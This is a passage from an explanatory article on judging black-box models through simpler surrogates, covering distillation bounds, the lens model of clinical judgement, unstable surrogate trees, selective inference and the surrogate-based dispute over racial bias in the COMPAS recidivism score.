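where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the differences over all labels and $p_g(X)_Y$ is the probability that the simple network gives to the right label. The factor of 2 has a simple explanation. When the complex network picks a wrong label, it can't have given the right one a probability above one half, so twice the probability it withheld from the right label is at least 1. Replacing the complex network's probability with the simple network's adds at most the gap between them.

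The last term involves only the simple network, whose low complexity gives a tighter guarantee from the same training data. The first term is harder to bound because the complex network may behave unusually on the data it was fitted to. But measuring the gap between two networks does not require knowing the right answers, so Hsu and colleagues generate many extra inputs by computer and compare the networks on those. The more inputs they generate, the less the complex network's complexity adds to the bound.

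This works only if the generated inputs cover the real ones. The bound multiplies the measured gap by the largest ratio of an input's real probability to its probability under the generator. If the generator almost never produces some common kind of input, the ratio is huge and the bound is useless. Hsu and colleagues give a generator that keeps the ratio near 4, given enough training data and assuming that the probability density of real inputs has no sudden jumps. Half the time it draws a completely random input, and otherwise it adds noise to a training example.

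"Enough" can be an impossible amount. The ratio exceeds 4 by a correction of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln n}}{n^{\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}}$$

for $n$ training examples with $d$ numbers each, where $\alpha$, at most 1, describes how smooth the density is. For photographs with about 3,000 numbers each, this expression does not even begin to fall until $n$ is far larger than any dataset could be. Half of the generated photographs would also be pure static, and the networks would have to agree on those as well.

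Distillation reduced the bound from near $10^{15}$ by a factor of $10^{10}$, but the result is still far above 1, so it guarantees nothing about these networks' error rates. The better evidence for the approach is that distillation removed a known defect of such bounds. For networks of three widths, from 64 to 1,024 units per layer, the standard calculation gave very different bounds before distillation and nearly the same bounds afterwards. Hsu and colleagues also prove a bound that does not need generated inputs, but it is much looser.

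The hospital's case is easier. The black box was not trained on the hospital's held-out patients, so the hospital can use the basic bound without measuring any model's complexity.

### Limiting the largest gap

An average can hide a bad subgroup, but a maximum cannot. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose measuring a model's maximum deviation from a trusted reference:

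$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D(f(x), f_0(x))$$

Here $f$ is the model under assessment, $f_0$ is a reference model that people already regard as safe, and $D$ is the gap between their outputs. The certification set $\mathcal{C}$ contains every input the model might conceivably receive, and very unlikely inputs, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, count as much as common ones.

The reference may also be something other than a surrogate, such as a risk score that doctors have used for decades, a small model that experts have checked, or an earlier version that a regulator has approved. When a company updates an approved medical device in the United States, a small maximum deviation could help the company show that the new version is substantially equivalent to the old one.

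Suppose the hospital's reference is an established risk score, and the black box's maximum deviation from it is 0.1. The two models' risk estimates then differ by at most 0.1 for every patient, so the limit holds in every subgroup. If both models flag patients at a risk of 0.5, they can disagree only about patients whose reference risk is between 0.4 and 0.6, so doctors can tell in advance which patients need a second look. The method is informative only if the models output scores, because with yes-or-no answers a single disagreement makes the maximum deviation as large as it can be.

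How hard it is to find the maximum deviation depends on the model. For two decision trees, the leaf-by-leaf comparison that can prove them identical also finds the largest gap. The maximum is also easy to find for an additive model, whose output depends on a sum of separate terms, one for each input. Wherever the reference model is constant, the computer can find the largest and smallest sums by choosing each input's value separately. For ensembles of trees, Wei and colleagues use a search that can stop at any time and report a range containing the maximum. For neural networks, they offer only general search techniques with weaker guarantees. A customer who can only query the black box can use such techniques to find large deviations but usually can't rule out larger ones.

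A small deviation means the black box is about as good as the reference and is wrong in about the same places. A black box that improves on the reference must differ from it somewhere. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, since one model may capture a useful pattern that the other does not. They are as interested in where the largest deviation occurs as in its size.

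### Skill or noise

None of these limits favours either model. The black box may be more accurate than the surrogate or less, depending on who is right when they disagree. For yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, and when they agree they are right or wrong together. The difference between their error rates is therefore

$$P(h \ne y) - P(g \ne y) = P(g = y,\, h \ne y) - P(h = y,\, g \ne y)$$

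The hospital can estimate this by finding out what the 30 patients needed, without reviewing the other 970. Suppose the black box was right about 20 of them and the rule about 10. The black box's error rate in the sample is then one percentage point lower than the rule's. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about 10% of the time, so the hospital would need more disagreements to be confident that the black box is more accurate.

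Scores need a different calculation, and psychologists worked it out in the 1960s with people as the black boxes. They called it the lens model, after earlier work by Egon Brunswik. A judge, such as a clinician, sees a set of cues about each case and gives a numerical judgement. The researcher fits two linear formulas to the same cues, one to predict the true outcomes and one to predict the judgements. The formula that predicts the judgements is a surrogate for the judge. The lens model equation is

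$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Its terms are all correlations:

- $r$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between judgements and outcomes.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcomes and their linear formula. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from a weighted sum of the cues.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judgements and their linear formula, which is the surrogate's fidelity.
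- $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas miss, that is, between the leftover part of the outcomes and the leftover part of the judgements.

The equation follows from splitting each quantity into a part that its formula predicts and a remainder. With everything scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1,

$$Y_e = R_e L_e + \sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,E_e, \qquad Y_s = R_s L_s + \sqrt{1-R_s^2}\,E_s$$

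where $Y_e$ is the outcome, $Y_s$ the judgement, $L$ a linear prediction and $E$ a remainder. The correlation $r$ is the average of $Y_e Y_s$. Multiplying out gives four products. Remainders from a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every cue, so the two products that pair a remainder with a linear prediction average zero. The other two are the terms of the equation.

The surrogate's own accuracy is $G R_e$, because replacing the judge with the formula is the same as setting $R_s$ to 1. Take $R_e = 0.7$, $R_s = 0.95$ and $G = 0.95$. The surrogate's accuracy is then 0.665 whatever the value of $C$, but the judge's is not:

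| $C$ | Judge's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.665 |
| 0.15 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.665 |

The surrogate has exactly the same fidelity when $C$ is 0 as when $C$ is 0.4. When $C$ is 0, whatever the surrogate misses is unrelated to the outcome, so leaving it out improves the predictions, whereas when $C$ is 0.4, leaving it out loses real predictive skill.

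Even a fidelity of 0.95 leaves room for either. The simple model leaves out less than 10% of the variance in the judgements, but the standard deviation of the missing part is the square root of that share, or about 31% of the judgements' standard deviation. If $C$ could take any value from −1 to 1, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.85. To find $C$, the researcher needs the true outcomes, which a test of agreement doesn't use.

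### Formulas that imitate experts

In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) explains how to model a clinician by finding a formula that reproduces their judgements of patients, each described by a fixed list of numbers. The formula may be a weighted sum of these numbers, or it may include products of them if the clinician reads one symptom differently when another is present. Hoffman considers the judgement process adequately described when the formula predicts the judgements well, with some allowance for simplicity and generality.

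A paramorphic model gives much the same judgements as the clinician without necessarily reaching them in the same way. The term comes from mineralogy, where a paramorph has the same chemical composition as another mineral but a different crystal structure.

A formula that mimics a clinician's judgements can give a large weight to a cue the clinician never used. In Hoffman's example, one cue has a correlation of 0.4 with the judgements, a second has none, and the cues have a correlation of 0.707 with each other. The best-fitting formula gives them weights of 0.8 and −0.566. The second weight would be the same even if the clinician had never seen the second cue, because that cue improves the fit by cancelling a part of the first that is unrelated to the judgements. Hoffman proposes a different measure of importance, which gives the second cue a weight of zero.

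In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether such formulas could be more accurate than the clinicians they imitate. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, seeing only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula to the ratings, without using the diagnoses.

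| | Fidelity $R_s$ | $C$ | Judge's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The typical psychologist was less accurate than the formula. The formula was more accurate in 26 of the 29 cases, according to *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (Bishop and Trout, 2005). Goldberg reports that the formulas were still generally more accurate when he built them on a small set of patients and tested them on new ones. His explanation is that people are inconsistent. They get bored, tired or distracted, and may judge the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer.

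The second row of the table supports this explanation. Averaging 29 people's ratings cancels much of their individual inconsistency, which makes the average easier to imitate, so fidelity rises from 0.77 to 0.89. Despite the higher fidelity, the surrogate does worse relative to the ratings it imitates, and is now slightly less accurate than they are. With much of the noise already gone, more of what the formula misses is skill.

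The psychologists' ratings followed some consistent patterns that the linear formulas missed. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalyses the same ratings with formulas that account for how spread out a patient's scores are, and these fit better than the linear formula did. The patterns were not necessarily useful, though, and the typical $C$ of 0.08 suggests that the psychologists gained only a little from whatever the linear formula left out.

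A surrogate's success doesn't show that it has captured the expert's knowledge. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that linear formulas with random weights also beat real judges, as long as each cue counted in the right direction. Equal weights can work too. In one example in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, an equally weighted sum of applicants' test scores, grades and a measure of selectivity had a correlation of 0.48 with how university staff later rated them as students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgements.

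Bishop and Trout reject the idea that the formula captures an expert's underlying competence and removes only the slips. Inconsistency does lower a judge's accuracy, according to the lens model equation. But if almost any sensible weights do well, the surrogate's accuracy may come from the choice of cues and from adding them up, and owe little to the particular expert. An accurate surrogate is then poor evidence that the judge it imitates is skilled.

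A larger review, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), found an average accuracy of 0.64 for surrogates and 0.55 for the judges they mimicked. It combined results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgements in all. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks.) The other averages in the 2007 version were 0.81 for $G$, 0.79 for $R_e$, 0.80 for $R_s$ and 0.05 for $C$.

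The surrogates' advantage averaged 0.11 for novices, whose average $C$ was 0.03, but only 0.01 for experts, whose average $C$ was 0.17. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experts may use non-linear patterns that a linear formula can't capture. A positive $C$ may also come from information that the judge has but the researcher left out. $C$ averaged 0.13 in tasks where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, and 0.03 where the researcher supplied them. The black box may have the same kind of advantage over the three-question rule, because it reads the whole record.

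These averages are rough. Only 27 of the tasks involved experts, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed $C$ was 0 when an experiment did not report it. They also calculated the surrogates' accuracy from the same cases used to fit the surrogates, and acknowledge that the proper test is on new cases.

A later review, Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), found a similar pattern. It excluded studies in which judges received feedback, because people in real jobs rarely do. In 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, the surrogate was more accurate than the judges. Its average advantage was 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so the review doesn't show that surrogates beat experts on average. Correcting a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall advantage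 to 0.23, which suggests the uncorrected figures may be too low.

### Surrogates that lose a network's skill

If a computer model always gives the same output for the same input, none of its disagreements with a surrogate come from the human inconsistency that Goldberg described. Some of them may still not make the model more accurate, because a network can learn accidental patterns in its training data. But the average of 29 psychologists is probably a better comparison for a black box than a single psychologist, and the surrogate was less accurate than that average.

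Eshbaugh measured what linear surrogates lose when they imitate neural networks. The linearity score, $\lambda(f)$, is the $R^2$ between a network's predictions and those of the best linear surrogate, so it measures fidelity for linear surrogates only. On an artificial curve that no straight line can follow, the network had an $R^2$ of 0.98 against the data, while the linearity score was about zero, a clear sign that the surrogate was a poor substitute for the network.

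Medical insurance costs gave no such warning. The linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92, but it predicted the real costs much less well than the network did:

| Model | $R^2$ against real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear formula fitted to the real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The network's advantage over a linear formula was 0.09. No linear surrogate could be expected to keep that advantage, because the formula fitted directly to the costs already shows roughly how well a linear model can do. The lens model equation gives an idea of how much skill was in the part of the network's predictions that the surrogate missed. If we treat the network as the judge and these $R^2$ values as squared correlations, $C$ has to be at least about 0.65, even if $G$ is 1. That is far above the 0.17 that Karelaia and Hogarth found for human experts.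 The surrogate missed only 8% of the variance in the network's predictions, but that 8% included much of the network's advantage over the linear formula.

The surrogate's further drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is harder to explain. If the network's errors had no linear relationship with the inputs, a line fitted to the network's predictions would have the same formula as one fitted to the real costs. If the whole drop of 0.11 came from such a relationship, a linear correction would raise the network's own $R^2$ from 0.87 to about 0.98. That seems too high for something as unpredictable as medical costs, so part of the drop may come from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the formulas. The comparison between 0.87 and 0.78 does not depend on this drop.

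In Eshbaugh's experiment with Californian house prices, fidelity was about the same in the middle range of incomes, on which Eshbaugh built both models, as in the top 10%, which neither model had seen. But the network's RMS error rose from 0.519 in the middle range to 0.927 in the top 10%. The surrogate's error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 lower in the top 10%. The surrogate had left out a pattern that was useful in the middle range but no longer held in the top 10%. Someone who checked only the fidelity scores would have seen no difference between the two groups.

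## Can the rules inside the simple model be relied on?

Surrogates with equal fidelity can use different rules to reach the same answers. The agreement test therefore does not show that the black box reacts to fever, even if one of the doctor's three questions is about fever. Anyone who wants to learn about the black box from a tree's questions, a formula's weights or a list of important features has to test those separately.

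### Would the same tree grow again?

A tree-growing program chooses one question at a time and never revises an earlier choice. If two questions are almost equally good at the top of the tree, a few cases can determine which one it picks, and every later question depends on that choice.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how often this happens. One of their black boxes was a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) that predicted depression from an 88-question survey. They built 100 surrogate trees for this forest. For each tree, they invented 4,500 patients by making small random changes to real ones, and labelled them with the forest's predictions. No two of the 100 trees had the same questions and cut-offs.

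Their remedy relies on the fact that a surrogate's builder can query the black box for as many labelled cases as needed. The method scores a question by the Gini index of the two groups it creates,

$$g = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the group that the black box puts in class $i$. The index is 0 if everyone in the group is in the same class and 0.5 if two classes are equally common. A question's score is the average for its two groups, weighted by their size, and lower is better. At each branch point the method then works as follows:

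1. Invent cases that would reach this point and run the black box on them.
2. Find the question with the lowest score.
3. For each rival question, estimate the probability that it would win on a fresh set of invented cases.
4. Add up these probabilities. If the total is below a chosen limit (10% in the experiments), accept the leading question. Otherwise, invent more cases and try again.

The third step treats the gap between two questions' scores as roughly normal, with variance $\sigma^2/n$ for $n$ cases. The observed gap and the gap in a fresh sample both contain sampling error, so the variance doubles. Against a single rival, the leader is safe if

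$$\hat g_{\text{rival}} - \hat g_{\text{leader}} > z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is about 1.28 for a 10% limit. The same formula predicts how many cases the builder will need. If 1,000 cases leave the rival with a 30% chance of winning, the gap is only 0.52 standard errors wide, and the builder needs about $1{,}000 \times (1.28/0.52)^2$, or 6,000 cases. Near ties can require millions, so Zhou and colleagues stopped at 500,000 per branch point and accepted whichever question was ahead.

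| Data | Different trees in 100 attempts, fixed sample | Different trees with the split test | Copies of the most common tree with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression survey | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Climate model crashes | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

The stabilised trees matched the forests about as well as the unstable ones did, so a fidelity score would not have revealed the instability. The test does not always solve this problem, as the last two rows show. Even for the depression survey, some branch points may have used all 500,000 cases without identifying a clearly best question. Small risks also add up across a tree, which can have 31 questions if it has six layers. If each question independently had a 5% chance of changing, the whole tree would come out the same only about 20% of the time.

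A second test deals with a different source of noise. The forest would have been slightly different if it had learned from other patients, so the lower branches of a surrogate may reproduce accidents of the forest's training data. Statisticians can estimate how much a random forest's predictions would vary for this reason. At each branch point, Zhou and colleagues took ten invented cases and tested whether the forest's predictions differed by more than this variation would explain. They repeated this with ten sets of cases and averaged the p-values. If the average is large, the builder should stop adding questions to that branch, because another would probably describe noise.

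On 500 artificial datasets in which a single question captured the whole pattern, this stopping rule added that question in all but three and never added another. On the real data, the p-values were still small when the trees reached their maximum depth, so the short trees had left out real structure in the forests. This includes the depression tree, which uses at most five questions and agrees with its forest about 90% of the time.

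The stopping rule needs a formula for how much the black box would vary with its training data, and few types of model have one. Zhou and colleagues also did not test whether a forest trained on other patients would lead to a different surrogate tree. Reproducibility matters when people read the tree to learn about the forest. If psychiatrists instead replace the forest with the five-question tree, its questions are the reasons for its decisions, even if luck affected which ones were selected. Even a reproducible question is only the best one for a tree of this kind on the invented patients, so the forest may use something else.

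### Which features belong in the formula?

People interpret a linear surrogate by reading its list of features and their weights. Builders often start with many features and keep those that seem to matter. Burns, Thomason and Tansey point out in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2020) that this exaggerates the importance of the remaining features, because some of them stood out by chance. The same problem arises when someone chooses the best of many surrogates.

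Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-test*, propose a procedure that allows for the selection:

1. **Screening:** SHAP, the local explanation method, divides each prediction among the features. The global score of feature $j$ is the average size of its share, $I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\phi_{ij}|$, where $\phi_{ij}$ is its share in case $i$. Only the features with the highest scores go forward.
2. **Fitting:** a linear formula imitates the black box's outputs using these features. A selection method such as the lasso, which pushes weak weights to exactly zero, removes some more.
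3. **Correction:** each remaining weight gets a p-value and a confidence interval that take the selection into account.

A simplified example shows why the correction matters. Suppose the procedure keeps a feature only if its weight is more than 2 standard errors from zero, and one feature's weight is 2.2 standard errors away. The ordinary p-value is about 0.028. But a feature with no effect passes the cut only 4.6% of the time, so among the no-effect features that pass, 0.028/0.046, or about 61%, have weights at least 2.2 standard errors from zero. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.61, which is no evidence that the feature has an effect.

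For the lasso, the corresponding condition is a list of linear inequalities that the black box's outputs must satisfy for these features to be selected. With everything else held fixed, the inequalities confine each estimated weight to an interval. The p-value then comes from a normal curve cut off at the ends of that interval.

A builder can avoid this calculation by choosing the features on half of the data and testing them on the other half. Kim and colleagues did this in all their experiments, so their results do not show how well the more elaborate correction works in practice. One black box predicted an air-quality index from pollution measurements:

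| Feature | SHAP score | Weight | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 0.449 | 0.0628 | 0.0462 to 0.0795 | below 0.0001 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.172 | 0.0060 | 0.0050 to 0.0069 | below 0.0001 |
| Carbon monoxide sensor | 0.093 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 to 0.0012 | below 0.0001 |
| Non-methane hydrocarbons | 0.082 | 0.0012 | 0.0008 to 0.0015 | below 0.0001 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 0.060 | 0.0014 | −0.0004 to 0.0032 | 0.12 |

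The black box does use nitrogen dioxide, although the last row might suggest otherwise. The feature's SHAP score would be exactly zero if none of the trees in the ensemble used it. The p-value applies only to the feature's weight in the best straight-line approximation. Calculating it also treats the gaps between the black box and the line as random noise, but the black box always gives the same output for the same input, and the gaps are really curves and interactions. With enough data, almost any weight that isn't exactly zero would become significant. Burns and colleagues similarly point out that changing any input to a neural network changes the output at least slightly, so the null hypothesis that the output does not depend on a feature is false before anyone collects data.

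The weights are also informative only to the extent that the linear model matches the black box. Kim and colleagues measured how much of the full model's test $R^2$ a linear model kept when it used only the chosen features. They call this fidelity, though they describe it as retained predictive performance. It was about 99% for air quality but only 43–49% for a dataset about mechanical movement. In the second case, even small p-values would describe a formula that misses most of what the black box does. Kim and colleagues advise caution when the fit is poor.

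Burns and colleagues test the black box directly. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether one patient's blood pressure influenced her risk score. It replaces her blood pressure with a value that would be plausible given the rest of her record, runs the black box again, and repeats this 99 times. If $t$ is the original score and $t_k$ the score after replacement $k$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : t_k \ge t\}}{K+1}$$

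If two of $K = 99$ replacements give a score at least as high as hers, $p$ is 3/100. A further correction limits the expected share of false discoveries when the hospital tests many features. In one photograph of two impalas, LIME highlighted the left one as the reason for the classifier's answer, while a faster version of the replacement test highlighted the right one. Painting over the right impala sharply reduced the classifier's probability for "impala", but painting over the left one hardly changed it. The replacement test needs query access to the black box and a good model of which replacements are plausible, and outsiders often have neither.

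### Comparing a score with the outcome

In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues could not query the black box. They had records of people's characteristics, the risk scores the black box had given those people, and their actual outcomes. From these records they built two models of the same readable type, a surrogate fitted to the risk scores and a model that predicts the outcomes. If predicted risk rises more steeply with age in the surrogate than in the outcome model, the black box may be overstating the effect of age.

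The comparison works because both models are additive, so each feature has its own curve and one curve can be subtracted from the other. (Two decision trees would be much harder to compare.) If the black box's scores do not rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome, Tan and colleagues first rescale them so that the two models are on the same scale. For feature $i$, let $s_i$ be its contribution in the surrogate and $o_i$ its contribution in the outcome model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

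$$s_i - o_i \pm 1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s_i) + \mathrm{Var}(o_i) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,o_i)}$$

The covariance term is needed because the two models learn from the same people and so share some errors. Tan and colleagues estimate all three quantities by refitting the models on many different splits of the data. The interval applies to only one point on a curve, such as age 50, so someone who scans the whole curve for a gap will find one by chance more than 5% of the time.

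They also propose a test for missing features. Suppose the black box used a fact that is missing from the records and helps to predict the outcome. The surrogate and the outcome model will then both be wrong about people for whom the fact matters, so the sizes of their errors should be positively correlated.

| Risk score | What it predicts | Surrogate's RMS error | Correlation of errors (95% interval) |
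|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-Frisk | Whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon | 0.00 on a scale of 0–5 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Chicago Police | Involvement in a shooting | 17.2 on a scale of 0–500 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Lending Club | Default on a loan | 2.60 on a scale of 2–36 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 2.01 on a scale of 1–10 | 0.10 to 0.13 |

Tan and colleagues could check the surrogate on two of the four scores because they already knew something about how those scores worked. The Stop-and-Frisk score is a published formula that adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Given 40 features, the surrogate recovered these weights and assigned zero to everything else. This was an easy case, since an additive model can express the formula exactly. The Chicago police say their score uses eight of the 16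 features in the data. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and almost none to the others, which include race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the unused features, so they contained information that the police could have used.

The comparison produced an unexpected finding for Lending Club, a company that arranges loans between individuals. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than for later loans. The effect was much weaker in the surrogate than in the outcome model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have been slow to update its score as conditions changed.

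COMPAS was the only score with clear signs of missing features. A random forest imitated it no better than the additive surrogate did, and adding data from 3,000 people reduced the surrogate's error only from 2.0 to 1.98, which also suggests that features were missing. The correlation between the two models' errors would be weaker evidence alone, because both models can make larger errors on the same hard cases for reasons other than missing features. The test also can't detect a feature that the black box used but that is unrelated to the outcome, which may be the kind an auditor most wants to find.

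### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicts whether COMPAS rated a person low risk or higher. This regression is a surrogate for COMPAS, and one of the regression's coefficients was the source of ProPublica's best-known claim about race.

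That coefficient was 0.477 for Black defendants, with a standard error of 0.069. The regression also included age, sex, the number of earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than otherwise similar white defendants to get a higher score. The regression's constant, −1.526, shows where this figure comes from. It describes a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no earlier crimes and does not reoffend. His chance of a higher score is

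$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.526}} \approx 17.9\%$$

Adding the coefficient of 0.477 raises the chance of a higher score from 17.9% to 25.9% for a Black man who is otherwise the same, which makes him about 45% more likely to get one. That percentage depends on which men are compared. For two men under 25 who are otherwise like these, the same coefficient makes the Black man only about 27% more likely to get a higher score.

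*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) argued that the regression used the wrong functional form for age, which made its race coefficient unreliable. Northpointe's documentation describes the raw score as a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the total. If the documentation is right, people with no criminal history who were first arrested at their current age should have the lowest scores for their age, and the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should be a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found a curve instead, and estimated that each extra year lowers the general score by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that.

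They then subtracted this curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race:

| Method | RMS error without race | RMS error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

For every model that used race, another was almost as accurate without it. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

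An earlier version of *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* wrongly stated that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published regression uses three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The journal version (2020) says instead that ProPublica "assumed a specific form for age". The objection to ProPublica's regression still holds, because the bands treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, whereas the estimated curve puts the younger one's raw score about 0.74 higher. If Black defendants are on average younger within each band, the regression will attribute part of the effect of age to race.

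A small change in RMS error can hide a substantial effect, which weakens the argument against ProPublica. In the linear model, adding race reduces the average squared error by about 0.011. About half of the defendants in ProPublica's regression are Black. If race were unrelated to the other inputs, a difference of $d$ between the two groups' scores would add $d^2/4$ to the average squared error of a model without race, so $d$ would be about 0.21. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, being nearly four years younger has the same effect for a defendant under 33. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, the same reduction could correspond to an even larger difference. Rudin and colleagues did not specify how small an effect of race would have to be to count as negligible. Their comparison shows that race isn't needed to imitate COMPAS well, but it doesn't show that similar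 Black and white defendants get similar scores.

ProPublica also had evidence that did not depend on the regression. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Rudin and colleagues reply that these rates do not adjust for age or criminal history, and that a model based on age alone is just as unfair by this measure. They do not dispute the rates themselves, only what can be inferred from them about how COMPAS works.

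Tan and colleagues' surrogate also assigned Black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcomes justified. It was fitted to the same records ProPublica used, so it does not independently confirm ProPublica's result. COMPAS uses up to 137 questionnaire items, and the records contain none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on drug use. Rudin and colleagues object that any surrogate fitted to such records can use age or race as a stand-in for the missing answers. Tan and colleagues' surrogate also assigns low risk to defendants aged 18 and 19, while the curve Rudin and colleagues reconstructed gives the youngest defendants the highest risk. Only 3% of the people in the records were between 18 and 20, which may partly explain the conflict.

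Rudin and colleagues' method is designed to handle missing answers, but it relies on assumptions about the people at the lower edge of the plot. They could check these assumptions only for the items they had, and they acknowledge that only COMPAS's designers can verify their reconstruction. They could not explain much of the remaining score from criminal history, and suggest it may depend heavily on questions such as how hard it is for a person to find a job above the minimum wage. If so, COMPAS could give different scores to Black and white defendants with similar records without using race. For this reason, Tan and colleagues include race in their surrogates even when a score does not use it. A race coefficient in a surrogate may therefore show a real difference in scores without showing how the black box calculates them.

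### When many surrogates match equally well

The COMPAS models with and without race are an example of multiplicity, which means that many models fit almost equally well but differ in other ways. The hospital could easily face the same problem. Suppose its 1,000 patients are half men and half women, and the black box flags 20 of each. One surrogate misses 15 of these 40 patients and wrongly flags 15 others, but within each sex it wrongly flags as many patients as it misses, so it also flags 20 men and 20 women. A second surrogate misses 15 women and wrongly flags 15 men, so it flags 35 men and only 5 women. Both surrogates have 97% fidelity, but anyone who used the second to judge the black box's fairness would conclude that the black box flags men seven times as often as women.

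Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, looked for such differences among copies of neural networks. Copying a commercial model through its answers is a form of theft, and people usually judge the copy by its fidelity. Baltz and colleagues copied each network with two methods, then made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its parts, a technique called dropout.

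Discrepancy and ambiguity measure how much the variants differ from the copy. Discrepancy is the highest disagreement rate between the copy and any single variant. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one variant disagrees with the copy. The two can differ widely. If each of 20 variants disagrees with the copy on five patients out of 1,000, and no two variants disagree with it on the same patient, discrepancy is 0.5% but ambiguity is 10%.

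| Task | Fidelity to the original | Discrepancy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person's income is above $50,000 | mostly above 85% | 8–10% | 20–74% |
| Whether a person has a job | about 94% or higher | 4–5% | 28–65% |
| Whether a person has moved house | above 94% | close to 0% | 40–100% |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | about 96% | below 4.4% | 30–74% |

For the first three tasks, the last two columns cover dropout rates up to 3%, where the variants stay closest to the copy.

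The ambiguity figures depend on the number of variants, and Baltz and colleagues made 5,000 at each dropout rate. If every variant independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing a person's prediction, more than 99% of people would get a different answer from at least one variant. Ambiguity can therefore reach 100% for the third task even though no single variant differs much from the copy. Discrepancy is more useful to someone who has to choose one surrogate. For income, it means that a builder could end up with either of two close imitations that disagree on up to a tenth of people.

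Fairness also varied across the variants. Baltz and colleagues compared results for white and Black people in the three census tasks. The gap between the groups was fairly stable for moving house but changed more for income and employment, including the gap in how often the model gave each group the favourable answer. They regard their results as conservative because they searched only near each copy, and surrogates with a different structure might differ more. However, the variants are randomly damaged copies rather than models trained to match the original as closely as possible, so some of the variation may not arise among surrogates people would actually build.

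Researchers can address multiplicity by reporting a range across surrogates instead of interpreting only one. Rudin and colleagues cite a separate analysis of COMPAS in which Fisher and colleagues considered all models of a given type that imitate the score well, and found those that depend most and least on race. If even the least dependent model needed race, the conclusion that the score depends on race would not rest on one builder's choices. If the range runs from no dependence to strong dependence, the scores and records are not enough to determine whether the score depends on race, and measuring fidelity more precisely on the same records would not help.

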